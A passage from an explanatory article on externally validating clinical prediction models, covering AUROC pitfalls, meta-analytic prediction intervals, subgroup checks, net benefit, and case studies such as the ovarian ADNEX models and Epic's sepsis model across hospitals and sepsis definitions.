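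Dropping difficult cases also inflates the result. Suppose 30 of the 40 infected patients at Hospital B have typical infections, and the model ranks them above 90% of the uninfected patients on average. The other ten have unusual infections, and the model ranks them above only 60% on average. The AUROC for all 40 is (30 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.60)/40 = 0.825. Without the ten unusual patients, it is 0.90. Testers can drop such patients by accident if they exclude everyone with incomplete records and unusual patients' records are more often incomplete.

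Using the test data to choose the risk threshold is a third error, because the threshold that looks best will partly reflect chance. Hospitals may have good reasons to use different thresholds, as they did with the sepsis model. They should either agree on a threshold with clinicians and patients before the test, or choose it using data from earlier patients and test it on later ones.

Researchers can make a model look better than it is by their choice of cohort. For example, adding healthy people with almost no risk raises the AUROC. Having an independent team test the model gives some protection against this. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery*, a review, describes a model whose AUROC was 0.85 in internal validation and 0.80 in its first external test. When another team tested it at hospitals in several countries, the AUROC was 0.63.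 Differences between the patients may explain much of that drop, so it doesn't prove that the cohort in the first external test inflated the AUROC.

### How oncology studies measure up

*Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (Whittle, Legha and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 287 studies of cancer prediction models published in June and July 2023. Only 89 (31%) included an external validation, and only three tested an existing model without also developing one. In 78 of the 89, researchers tested a model they had developed in the same study. In 32, the test data came from splitting a dataset by period or place.

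Of the 89 studies, 57 (64%) assessed calibration and 33 (37%) assessed clinical usefulness. Just over half gave confidence intervals for performance, and a quarter explained how they had calculated the predictions. One study reported a sample-size calculation. Riley and colleagues did not publish their articles explaining these methods to a general medical readership until January 2024, though the formulas had been available since 2021.

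Two of the 89 studies were registered and one made its protocol available, so readers can rarely check whether the researchers chose the cohort and threshold in advance. Thirty-one studies had clustered data, such as patients from several centres, but none of the 31 examined whether performance differed between centres or subgroups.

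## Judging a model across many patient cohorts

A model's performance varies between hospitals, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bowel cancer would return within five years of surgery to remove tumours that had spread to the liver. They built models on 157 patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and tested them in three other cities. Predicted and observed risks differed by less than 10 percentage points on average in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but by nearly 35 points in Graz. Tests in Rotterdam and Yokohama alone would have missed this problem. About a quarter of patients in Baltimore, Rotterdam and Yokohama were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 62% in Graz.

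Testing at many hospitals reveals this variation only if researchers keep each hospital's results separate. If they pool all the patients into one AUROC, the largest hospitals dominate it. The pooled AUROC also compares patients at different hospitals, which no doctor needs to do. With four hospitals of equal size and incidence, three-quarters of the pairs it compares contain patients from different hospitals. These pairs can inflate the AUROC, as they did for the pneumonia network.

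Researchers often ignore differences between centres when they develop a model. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 randomly chosen studies that had developed cardiovascular models on data from several centres. In 39 of them, the analysis ignored which centre each patient came from. Only nine reported the number of patients at each centre.

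### The claim that no model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues base their claim that there is no such thing as a validated model on three premises:

- Patients vary between places, even when studies use the same entry criteria. At the nine largest centres in a study of ovarian tumours, the average age ranged from 43 to 56.
- Measurements vary. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52.
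- Patients and measurements change over time. Models of kidney injury built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals kept an AUROC of about 0.75 until 2012, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

Van Calster and colleagues would stop calling models "externally valid" because performance will differ between places and periods. Like Collins and colleagues, they question why some journals require an external validation with every new model.

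A hospital still has to decide whether to use a model, and "never validated" doesn't help it choose because the label applies equally to excellent and useless models. The argument also doesn't establish how much performance varies. If a model's AUROC is between 0.88 and 0.90 everywhere, the variation hardly matters. Van Calster and colleagues accept that hospitals have to decide, and recommend testing a model locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. They are right to reject "validated" as a permanent label, but a hospital also needs to know how large the variation is.

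### Internal–external cross-validation

Developers with data from several hospitals or studies can measure the variation while they build the model. In internal–external cross-validation, they leave out one whole site at a time instead of a random tenth of the patients. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, applied it to 12 studies of 10,002 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg veins. With 12 studies, the steps are:

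1. Set aside every patient from one study.
2. Build a model on the other 11 studies, repeating every step that goes into the real model.
3. Test it on the study set aside, and record the AUROC, the calibration slope and the O:E ratio with their standard errors.
4. Do the same for each of the other studies, which gives 12 results for every measure.
5. Calculate the average and the spread of the results.
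6. Build the final model on all 12 studies.

The schizophrenia models built on four trials and tested on the fifth went through the same procedure.

Baseline risk differs between sites, so developers have to decide which intercept to use at the site they leave out. Snell and colleagues first used the average intercept of the other 11 studies. The model then predicted almost exactly the right number of clots on average, but in a new population the number could be anywhere from 59% too low to 154% too high. When they estimated the intercept from the study they had left out, the range narrowed to between 5% and 14% too high. This gave the model an unfair advantage, because it used the outcomes of the patients it was tested on, but the narrower range still suggests that most of the error in the total came from differences in baseline risk. The new intercept did not improve the calibration slope,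 which averaged 0.98 but could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4 in a new population.

Like ordinary cross-validation, this procedure never tests the final model. It also tests performance only at the kinds of site in the data. Wynants and colleagues point out that good results across specialist hospitals in one country do not show how a model will perform in general practice or abroad. Hospitals that join studies may also differ from other hospitals because they have a special interest in the disease.

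### The average, the spread and the next hospital

Researchers can combine the results from different sites in a random-effects meta-analysis. It assumes that each site i has its own true performance μᵢ, and that these true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The observed result yᵢ also contains chance error, with a standard error sᵢ that gets smaller as the number of patients rises:

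yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, sᵢ²) and μᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The between-site variance, τ², would remain even if every site had a million patients. To estimate the mean, researchers give each site a weight of 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), where sᵢ² is the sampling variance of that site's estimate. When sites truly differ a lot, a large hospital therefore gets only slightly more weight than a small one.

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the mean. A hospital that wants to know how the model will perform on its own patients needs the prediction interval, which is wider:

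mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k sites, because τ² is an estimate. As the number of sites grows, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than about 1.96τ on either side of the mean.

The formula assumes that the true values are normally distributed. In simulations, Snell, Ensor and colleagues (*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, 2017) found that AUROCs were often skewed across sites and that converting them to log-odds (logits) largely corrected this. They recommend the logit scale for the AUROC, the logarithm for the ratio of expected to observed outcomes, and no conversion for the calibration slope. For example, the prediction interval for QRISK2's AUROC in 25 general practices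 was 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale and 0.69 to 0.97 without conversion.

This example uses four AUROCs, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, which span the range found for the sepsis model at four US health systems. The samples at those health systems were very large, so the example omits chance error within each site.

1. The logits, ln[AUROC/(1 − AUROC)], are 1.516, 1.735, 2.197 and 2.442. Their mean is 1.973, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88.
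2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.536, so τ² = 0.536/3 = 0.179.
3. SE² = 0.179/4 = 0.045.
4. With four sites there are two degrees of freedom, and t is 4.30. The interval is 1.973 ± 4.30 × √(0.179 + 0.045), or −0.06 to 4.01.
5. Converted back, the AUROC at a fifth site could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.98.

This interval runs from slightly worse than chance to almost perfect, although no site was below 0.82. It is so wide mainly because four sites provide little information about how much sites differ. If τ² were known to be 0.179, t would be 1.96 and the interval would be 0.74 to 0.95. The same spread across 24 sites would give almost the same interval, 0.75 to 0.95. The extremes of the wide interval are unlikely. By the same formula, the AUROC at the fifth site has an 83% chance of being above 0.80 and less than a 3% chance of being below 0.50.

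All these figures depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with only four sites. The logits may not be normally distributed, and the fifth hospital may not resemble the first four. For example, all four health systems had tuned the sepsis model to their own past patients, so the interval doesn't apply to a hospital that skips this step.

### A covid-19 model in 24 cohorts

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. One of them, the Wang clinical model, predicts death in hospital from only age, high blood pressure and heart disease. They tested it in 24 cohorts of between 25 and 25,056 patients:

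| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.63–0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.52–0.82 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.34–0.66 |

The prediction interval for the slope is entirely below 1, so the model's predictions will be too extreme at almost every hospital. Its developers could largely fix that with one correction for all hospitals, but this would not work for the O:E ratio because it varies too much between them. At one new hospital the model might predict over four times as many deaths as occur, and at another only about half as many. Based on these figures, the chance that the ratio at a new hospital will be between 0.8 and 1.25 is only about one in four. De Jong and colleagues had to estimate the model's intercept from a published chart, but an error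 there would mostly shift the average ratio and could not explain the spread.

More than half of the patients came from a single Mexican dataset, and de Jong and colleagues estimated that the models' AUROCs were lowest in Mexico. A single AUROC for all patients would mainly have reflected the models' performance there.

The average was even more misleading for the Xie model, another of the eight. Its average O:E ratio was 0.96, the closest to 1 of any model, but the prediction interval was 0.21 to 4.28. The 4C Mortality Score had the highest average AUROC, at 0.80, with a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86, but only six cohorts had recorded the data it needs.

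### Ovarian tumour models at 17 centres

Performance can be much more consistent than this. Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, compared six models on 4,905 women at 17 centres. The centres differed greatly, with tumours classified as malignant in 1 of 91 women at one centre in Milan and 161 of 367 at another. The average AUROC was 0.94 for ADNEX and 0.89 for the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), an older score that several countries still recommend. RMI's AUROC also varied the most between centres, with a prediction interval of 0.74 to 0.96.

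*ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) later combined results from 43 centres in 18 countries. The average AUROC was 0.93, with a prediction interval of 0.85 to 0.98, so a new centre can expect ADNEX to rank tumours well. The accuracy of its predicted risks is less certain, because few of the studies checked calibration, and in the 17-centre study calibration varied between centres for every model.

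Both results may be better than an ordinary hospital would get. The 17-centre study began with 36 centres, and Van Calster and colleagues excluded 19 that had recruited too few patients, recruited selectively or followed patients up poorly. Everyone who did the scans was certified in the method or trained others in it.

### Subgroups of patients

A model that performs well on average can still do badly for older patients, for women, for an ethnic minority or in one type of care. Researchers should look for such differences, though these are easy to misread.

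Small samples are the most common problem. With 860 patients at Hospital A, the margin of error for the infection model's AUROC was 0.04. For a group that makes up a tenth of those patients, it would be about 0.11.

Researchers who compare many subgroups will also find differences by chance. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and they make ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. They can also make the opposite mistake of treating a statistically non-significant difference in a small subgroup as proof that the model works equally well there.

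Some measures differ between groups even when the model predicts risk correctly in both. If infections are less common among younger patients, the PPV will be lower for them, as it was at Hospital B. The AUROC can mislead too. In the earlier example with two age groups, it was 0.67 overall but 0.50 within each group, because everyone in a group had the same predicted risk.

A real difference in a model's performance between two groups of patients can be hard to interpret. In the ovarian study, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.92 among women who went straight to surgery and 0.89 among the 1,958 whom doctors monitored with scans. Only 2% of the monitored women had a malignant tumour, and the tumours in this group were probably more alike, so even a perfect model might have had a lower AUROC for them. But all the models overestimated these women's risk, which is a fault. The developers had used data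 only from women who had surgery.

A fair comparison should therefore start with calibration, since a predicted risk of 10% should match an observed rate of 10% in every group. Researchers should choose a few groups in advance and report an interval for each. They should also check that the data are equally good across groups. In the ovarian study, 77% of the women whom the examiner advised to have monitoring had no result for a blood test that ADNEX can use, compared with 32% of those advised to have surgery. Pathologists examined the tumours that surgeons removed, while the diagnosis of the remaining tumours usually depended on later scans.

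Where possible, researchers should compare the groups within each hospital and then combine the differences in a meta-analysis, as Snell and colleagues suggested in 2016. Otherwise, if most patients from an ethnic minority attend a hospital where the model does badly for everyone, the model will seem to do badly for that minority. This method can't compare types of care setting, because each hospital belongs to only one type. The ovarian study compared nine oncology centres with eight others, so for this question it had 17 observations, one per centre, rather than 4,905.

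### Turning the spread into a decision

A hospital can get a yes-or-no answer from these results if it first defines acceptable performance. Snell and colleagues defined good performance as an AUROC of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The blood clot model had a 3% chance of meeting both criteria in a new population. Lowering the required AUROC to 0.65 raised the chance to 43%, and also accepting slopes from 0.8 to 1.2 raised it to 73%.

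They did the same for a model of death from breast cancer, using data from eight countries. The model had a 22% chance of performing well in a new country when it used the average baseline risk of the other countries, and a 15% chance when it used that of the nearest country. The chance rose to 67% when they estimated the baseline risk from patients in the new country, but that figure is probably too high because they tested the model on the same patients.

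Whether a test is likely to perform well enough in a new population depends heavily on the criterion. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* gives an example of a test with only a 19% chance that its sensitivity and specificity would both exceed 80% in a new population, but a 78% chance that its PPV would be at least 95%. A doctor could reasonably use this test to confirm a disease, but it would miss too many patients to be a good screening test.

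Net benefit is a better criterion because it reflects the decision doctors have to make. Wynants, Riley and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the clinical utility of tests and prediction models in diverse settings*, proposed a meta-analysis that combines each site's sensitivity, specificity and incidence. It gives a prediction interval for net benefit and the probability that a model will be useful at a new site, meaning its net benefit will be higher than that of treating everyone or no one.

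In *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare the two models for deciding which women to refer to an oncology centre, accepting up to ten referrals for each cancer. Among women who had surgery, the probability of being useful at a new centre was 96% for ADNEX and 15% for RMI, despite RMI's average AUROC of 0.85. At the usual cutoffs, RMI found only 61% of the cancers, compared with 93% for ADNEX. At these cutoffs, with average sensitivity and specificity, RMI is better than referring everyone only where fewer than about 21% of tumours are malignant, compared with about 55% for ADNEX.

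A model counts as useful here if its net benefit is even slightly higher than that of the simple policies. A hospital could require a larger advantage, such as at least 0.01, to allow for the cost of running the model. An advantage of 0.01 is equivalent to one more correct referral per 100 women with no more unnecessary referrals. Like the risk threshold, this margin should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

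The estimated probability that ADNEX would be useful at a new centre depends on the quality of the studies used to calculate it. In their 2024 review, Barreñada and colleagues rated 91% of the ADNEX validations at high risk of bias, often because the samples were small or the researchers had excluded patients with missing data. Three of the reviewers belonged to the group that developed ADNEX, although two outside statisticians assessed that group's studies. The estimate was 95% using all the studies and 89% using only those at low risk of bias. At 89%, about one new centre in nine would do at least as well by referring everyone or no one. A centre can find out whether it is one of them only by testing the model on its own patients.

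## What tests at other hospitals have found

When researchers test a model at another hospital, its accuracy usually falls a little and sometimes falls a lot. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies of neural networks that diagnose disease from medical images. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, 70 did worse on external data than on internal data, and 21 did worse by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies differed too much in their diseases, images and performance measures for Yu and colleagues to calculate an average.

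*Radiology artificial intelligence* is a review of 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019, only 77 of which allowed a comparison between internal and external results. Performance in those 77 fell by 6% on average on external tests. The loss was 10% or less in 60 of them, and results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. More recent comparisons are scarce too. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* includes only six studies from 2022 to 2025, all based on old records, because so few reported both internal and external tests.

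Models used in intensive care also tend to perform worse at other hospitals. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers 572 studies of models that predict events such as death, sepsis or kidney injury. Researchers had tested the model on records from another hospital in only 84 of these studies. After allowing for chance, the AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the other hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the comparisons and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391. By comparison, the median AUROC of the 104 cardiovascular models fell by 0.12 when researchers tested them on patients from clinical trials.

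A model can become much less useful at a new hospital even if its AUROC drops only a little. The intensive-care review cites a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, between 12 hours before sepsis began and 3 hours after. On that score, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

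The intensive-care studies also cover a narrow range of hospitals. Of the 84 with an external test, 67 used MIMIC, a public database from a single US hospital, and 36 used only MIMIC and one other public database. A model that does well on both may still fail in a German or Vietnamese hospital.

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked at systems that were already approved or in use. They gathered 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, in which AI and clinicians had judged the same cases. In the country or city where developers had built the system, AI was right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3%. Elsewhere, AI was right in 74.1% and clinicians in 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

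The two groups contain different systems for different diseases, so the difference between them doesn't mean that a typical system loses nine percentage points when it moves to another hospital. Across all the studies, clinicians were right in 77.8% of cases, which is higher than in either group, so either some studies belong to neither group or one of the numbers is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also treat the lack of a significant difference as a sign that AI performs about as well as clinicians. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was right in 76.7% of cases and clinicians in 82.2%. Only about eight studies came from those countries, too few to rule out that AI is worse there.

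*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) reports similar average sensitivity for 20 studies with only internal tests (0.92) and nine with external ones (0.90). But the prediction interval for the external tests was 0.32 to 0.99, so sensitivity at a new hospital is hard to predict, and a model might miss about two-thirds of the lupus patients there.

### Which results get published

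All these reviews depend on what researchers chose to publish. Developers whose model fails at a second hospital may leave that test out of the paper or publish nothing, which would make models look more transportable than they are. The intensive-care reviewers saw no obvious sign of this. But they point out that developers who plan an external test may build more robust models, so the other 488 models might lose more than 0.037.

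Publication bias can also exaggerate the drop. A model with an impressive internal result is easier to publish, and some of those results are high because of luck or mistakes, such as choosing the predictors before splitting the data. Those results would fall in any new test, even at the same hospital. Independent researchers may also find it easier to publish evidence that a well-known product fails than evidence that it works as advertised. Nobody has measured which of these biases is larger.

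Publication bias may also differ between countries. Chen and colleagues suspect that researchers in rich countries publish both successes and failures, while those in poorer countries publish mostly successes. If so, AI does worse in poorer countries than the published studies suggest.

Reviewers should be suspicious of models that improve at a new hospital. The new data may overlap with the development data, or the new patients may be easier to diagnose. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes one such case from the radiology review, where the external data were a public collection of very straightforward breast ultrasound images. The intensive-care reviewers suggest building a second model on the new hospital's data alone. If that model also scores unusually high, the patients there are probably easier to predict.

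### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. A team at the University of Michigan, including some of the researchers who later ran the four-system study, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model flagged nearly one in five patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

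Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

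The next study tested the same version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from 2020 to mid-2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and between 0.60 and 0.72 at the other seven, where 4% to 8% had it. A likely reason is that very ill patients have abnormal vital signs and blood tests whether or not they have sepsis, which makes those with sepsis harder to distinguish from those without it.

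The results for individual hospitals come from Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, who obtained them from the researchers. They combined published tests of five Epic models and compared the average AUROCs with Epic's own figures:

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
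| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model was accurate on average, but the AUROC at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. For the sepsis model, data from 11 sites give a prediction interval for the AUROC of about 0.49 to 0.78, so Epic's range was optimistic for nearly any hospital.

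The sepsis average covers a narrow range of hospitals, since nine of its 11 results come from one network and the other two from Michigan. It also omits at least two studies. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83. The other is *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which Wong and colleagues list among the tests in which the model did poorly.

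An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models. The spokesperson added that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that Epic already advises customers to do this kind of local testing. The sepsis results are indeed all for the first version, but they still matter to organisations that have kept it.

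### The second version at four health systems

Epic replaced the original regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Hospitals can also retrain the new version on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. The study of 227,091 encounters by Wong and colleagues gives the following results, with each health system's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

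| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model did better than the old one at every site. Wong and colleagues ran the old version in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outside researchers found.

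All four health systems had retrained the model, so Wong and colleagues tested four related models on later patients from the same places. This was not strictly an external validation of one unchanged model.

The four sites rank differently by AUROC than by PPV. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but one in five flagged patients there had sepsis, compared with one in four in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Michigan had the lowest score on both measures.

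Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital. It did best at the two systems where most cases began in the emergency department. The type of hospital could also explain the difference, since Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, whose patients tend to have longer and more complicated stays. Four systems are too few to separate these explanations.

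Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That threshold would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, though at Emory it would also cause more false alarms than a threshold of 37.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if basic blood count results aren't back. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the sensitivity is about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.70) and 54% at Emory (0.60 × 0.90). Perhaps no model could have warned doctors much earlier about someone who arrived with sepsis, but a hospital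 should know that this one won't help with these patients.

### One score per stay or every score

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so testers have to decide what to count as a prediction. Researchers at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, counted predictions in two ways for the same 31,951 hospital stays. They used Epic's standard version of the model without retraining it, and clinicians didn't see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once and 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately.

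To count each stay once, they took one score from each patient:

- For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began.
- For a patient who didn't, they took the highest score of the whole stay.

To count predictions separately, they went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

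Suppose a patient triggers an alert on Monday, another on Tuesday and a third on Thursday afternoon, and develops sepsis on Thursday evening. The analysis by stay counts this as one success and leaves out the Monday and Tuesday alerts because they came more than eight hours before the sepsis. The analysis by prediction counts those two alerts as false alarms, as the staff who answered them probably would have.

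Length of stay can also raise the AUROC in the analysis by stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, and a stay of that length produces about 19 scores. A patient with sepsis can have up to 32 scores in the eight-hour window. If all the scores were random numbers, the highest of 32 would exceed the highest of 19 in 32/(32 + 19), or 63%, of pairs, so a useless model would have an AUROC of 0.63. The real effect is smaller, because a patient's scores change slowly and some patients without sepsis stay for days, which gives them more chances of a high score.

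Another reason is that the two analyses compare different patients. The analysis by stay compares people who went home after a few hours with people who became seriously ill, and most of those pairs are easy to rank. The analysis by prediction compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. Those still there after 30 hours are nearly all quite ill, so they are harder to rank.

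Other researchers have found smaller differences between the two kinds of analysis. Wong and colleagues also counted every prediction and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. They appear to have pooled predictions from all hours, whereas the Tufts team averaged separate results for each hour. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so pooling somewhat raises a model's AUROC just because the model gives higher scores early on. The local retraining may also have helped.

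The choice of analysis changes the false alarm rate even more than it changes the AUROC. At a threshold of 25, the Tufts team found six false alarms for every true one when it analyzed whole hospital stays and 24 when it analyzed individual predictions. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis.

Many hospitals let staff silence a patient's alerts for some hours. When the Tufts team simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an earlier false alarm, which muted the alert that would have come at the right time. This result may understate the model's value, since a nurse who silenced an alert has at least looked at the patient and may be watching more closely.

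Which of the two analyses is right depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay can reasonably count stays. One that interrupts a doctor with each alert should count predictions, because each interruption takes time and an alert two days too early doesn't help the doctor decide when to act.

### Three definitions of sepsis

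There is no single test for sepsis, so researchers identify cases from combinations of orders, vital signs and laboratory results. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, after retraining it on about 250,000 earlier encounters. They then evaluated the same scores against three definitions:

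- Sepsis-3 is common in research. It requires a suspected infection, which Dutta and colleagues recognised from orders for cultures and antibiotics, together with failing organs. Epic's model learns from this definition.
- SEP-1 is the basis for reporting hospital quality to Medicare. It requires failing organs and at least two general signs of inflammation.
- The Adult Sepsis Event is a definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally. It requires several days of antibiotics, which excludes many patients whose doctors suspected an infection but soon ruled it out.

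The results for 198,494 encounters were:

| | Adult Sepsis Event | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 3,881 | 5,832 | 2,366 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 1.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| PPV at the best-balanced threshold | 5.9% | 11.4% | 6.8% |

All three columns use the same model, patients and scores but different definitions of sepsis, so a supplier could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 even though another definition gives 0.85. The AUROC was higher for definitions that put the onset later, perhaps because the model had more data by then. SEP-1 also relies on measurements that the model uses, such as heart rate and temperature, which may make SEP-1 cases easier to predict.

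SEP-1 had the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 had the highest PPV. Dutta and colleagues say in their summary that performance was best for Sepsis-3. That is reasonable for a hospital worried about false alarms, but Sepsis-3 had the highest PPV mainly because more than twice as many patients met its criteria.

The choice of patients affected the AUROC even more than the definition of sepsis did. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from giving low scores to patients who were sent home. When Dutta and colleagues counted every prediction, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on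 the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Testing before treatment begins

A sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. A validation study can still count it as a success if it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, which may happen hours after treatment starts. The first version of the model made this problem worse by using antibiotic orders as a predictor. Its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, so some of its measured accuracy could reflect the doctor's judgment.

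To avoid this, testers find the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, usually an order for antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate. They then discard all later scores and measure how well the earlier ones predict sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that did this for the first version of the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so it was no better than chance before treatment began.

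That study and the one that used diagnosis codes produced the two ends of the 0.47 to 0.83 range that the Tufts researchers quote from earlier tests of the first version. Differences between hospitals explain only part of that range, since Kamran and colleagues got both 0.62 and 0.47 for the same model at Michigan.

The second version did much better. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first of the three kinds of order, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients the model flagged before clinicians acted, the median warning was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. Even with seven hours' warning, patients may not benefit, and finding out would require trials of the alerts themselves.

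Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their Sepsis-3 results support this for scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but for scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients left in this analysis. If those patients were also more alike, some of the fall in AUROC comes from case mix. Even so, the results do not show that the model performs equally well before clinicians suspect sepsis.

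### Models that kept their accuracy

Some models do well at hospitals that had no part in building them. One is Sepsis Watch, from Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, and they conclude that the model is robust and portable.

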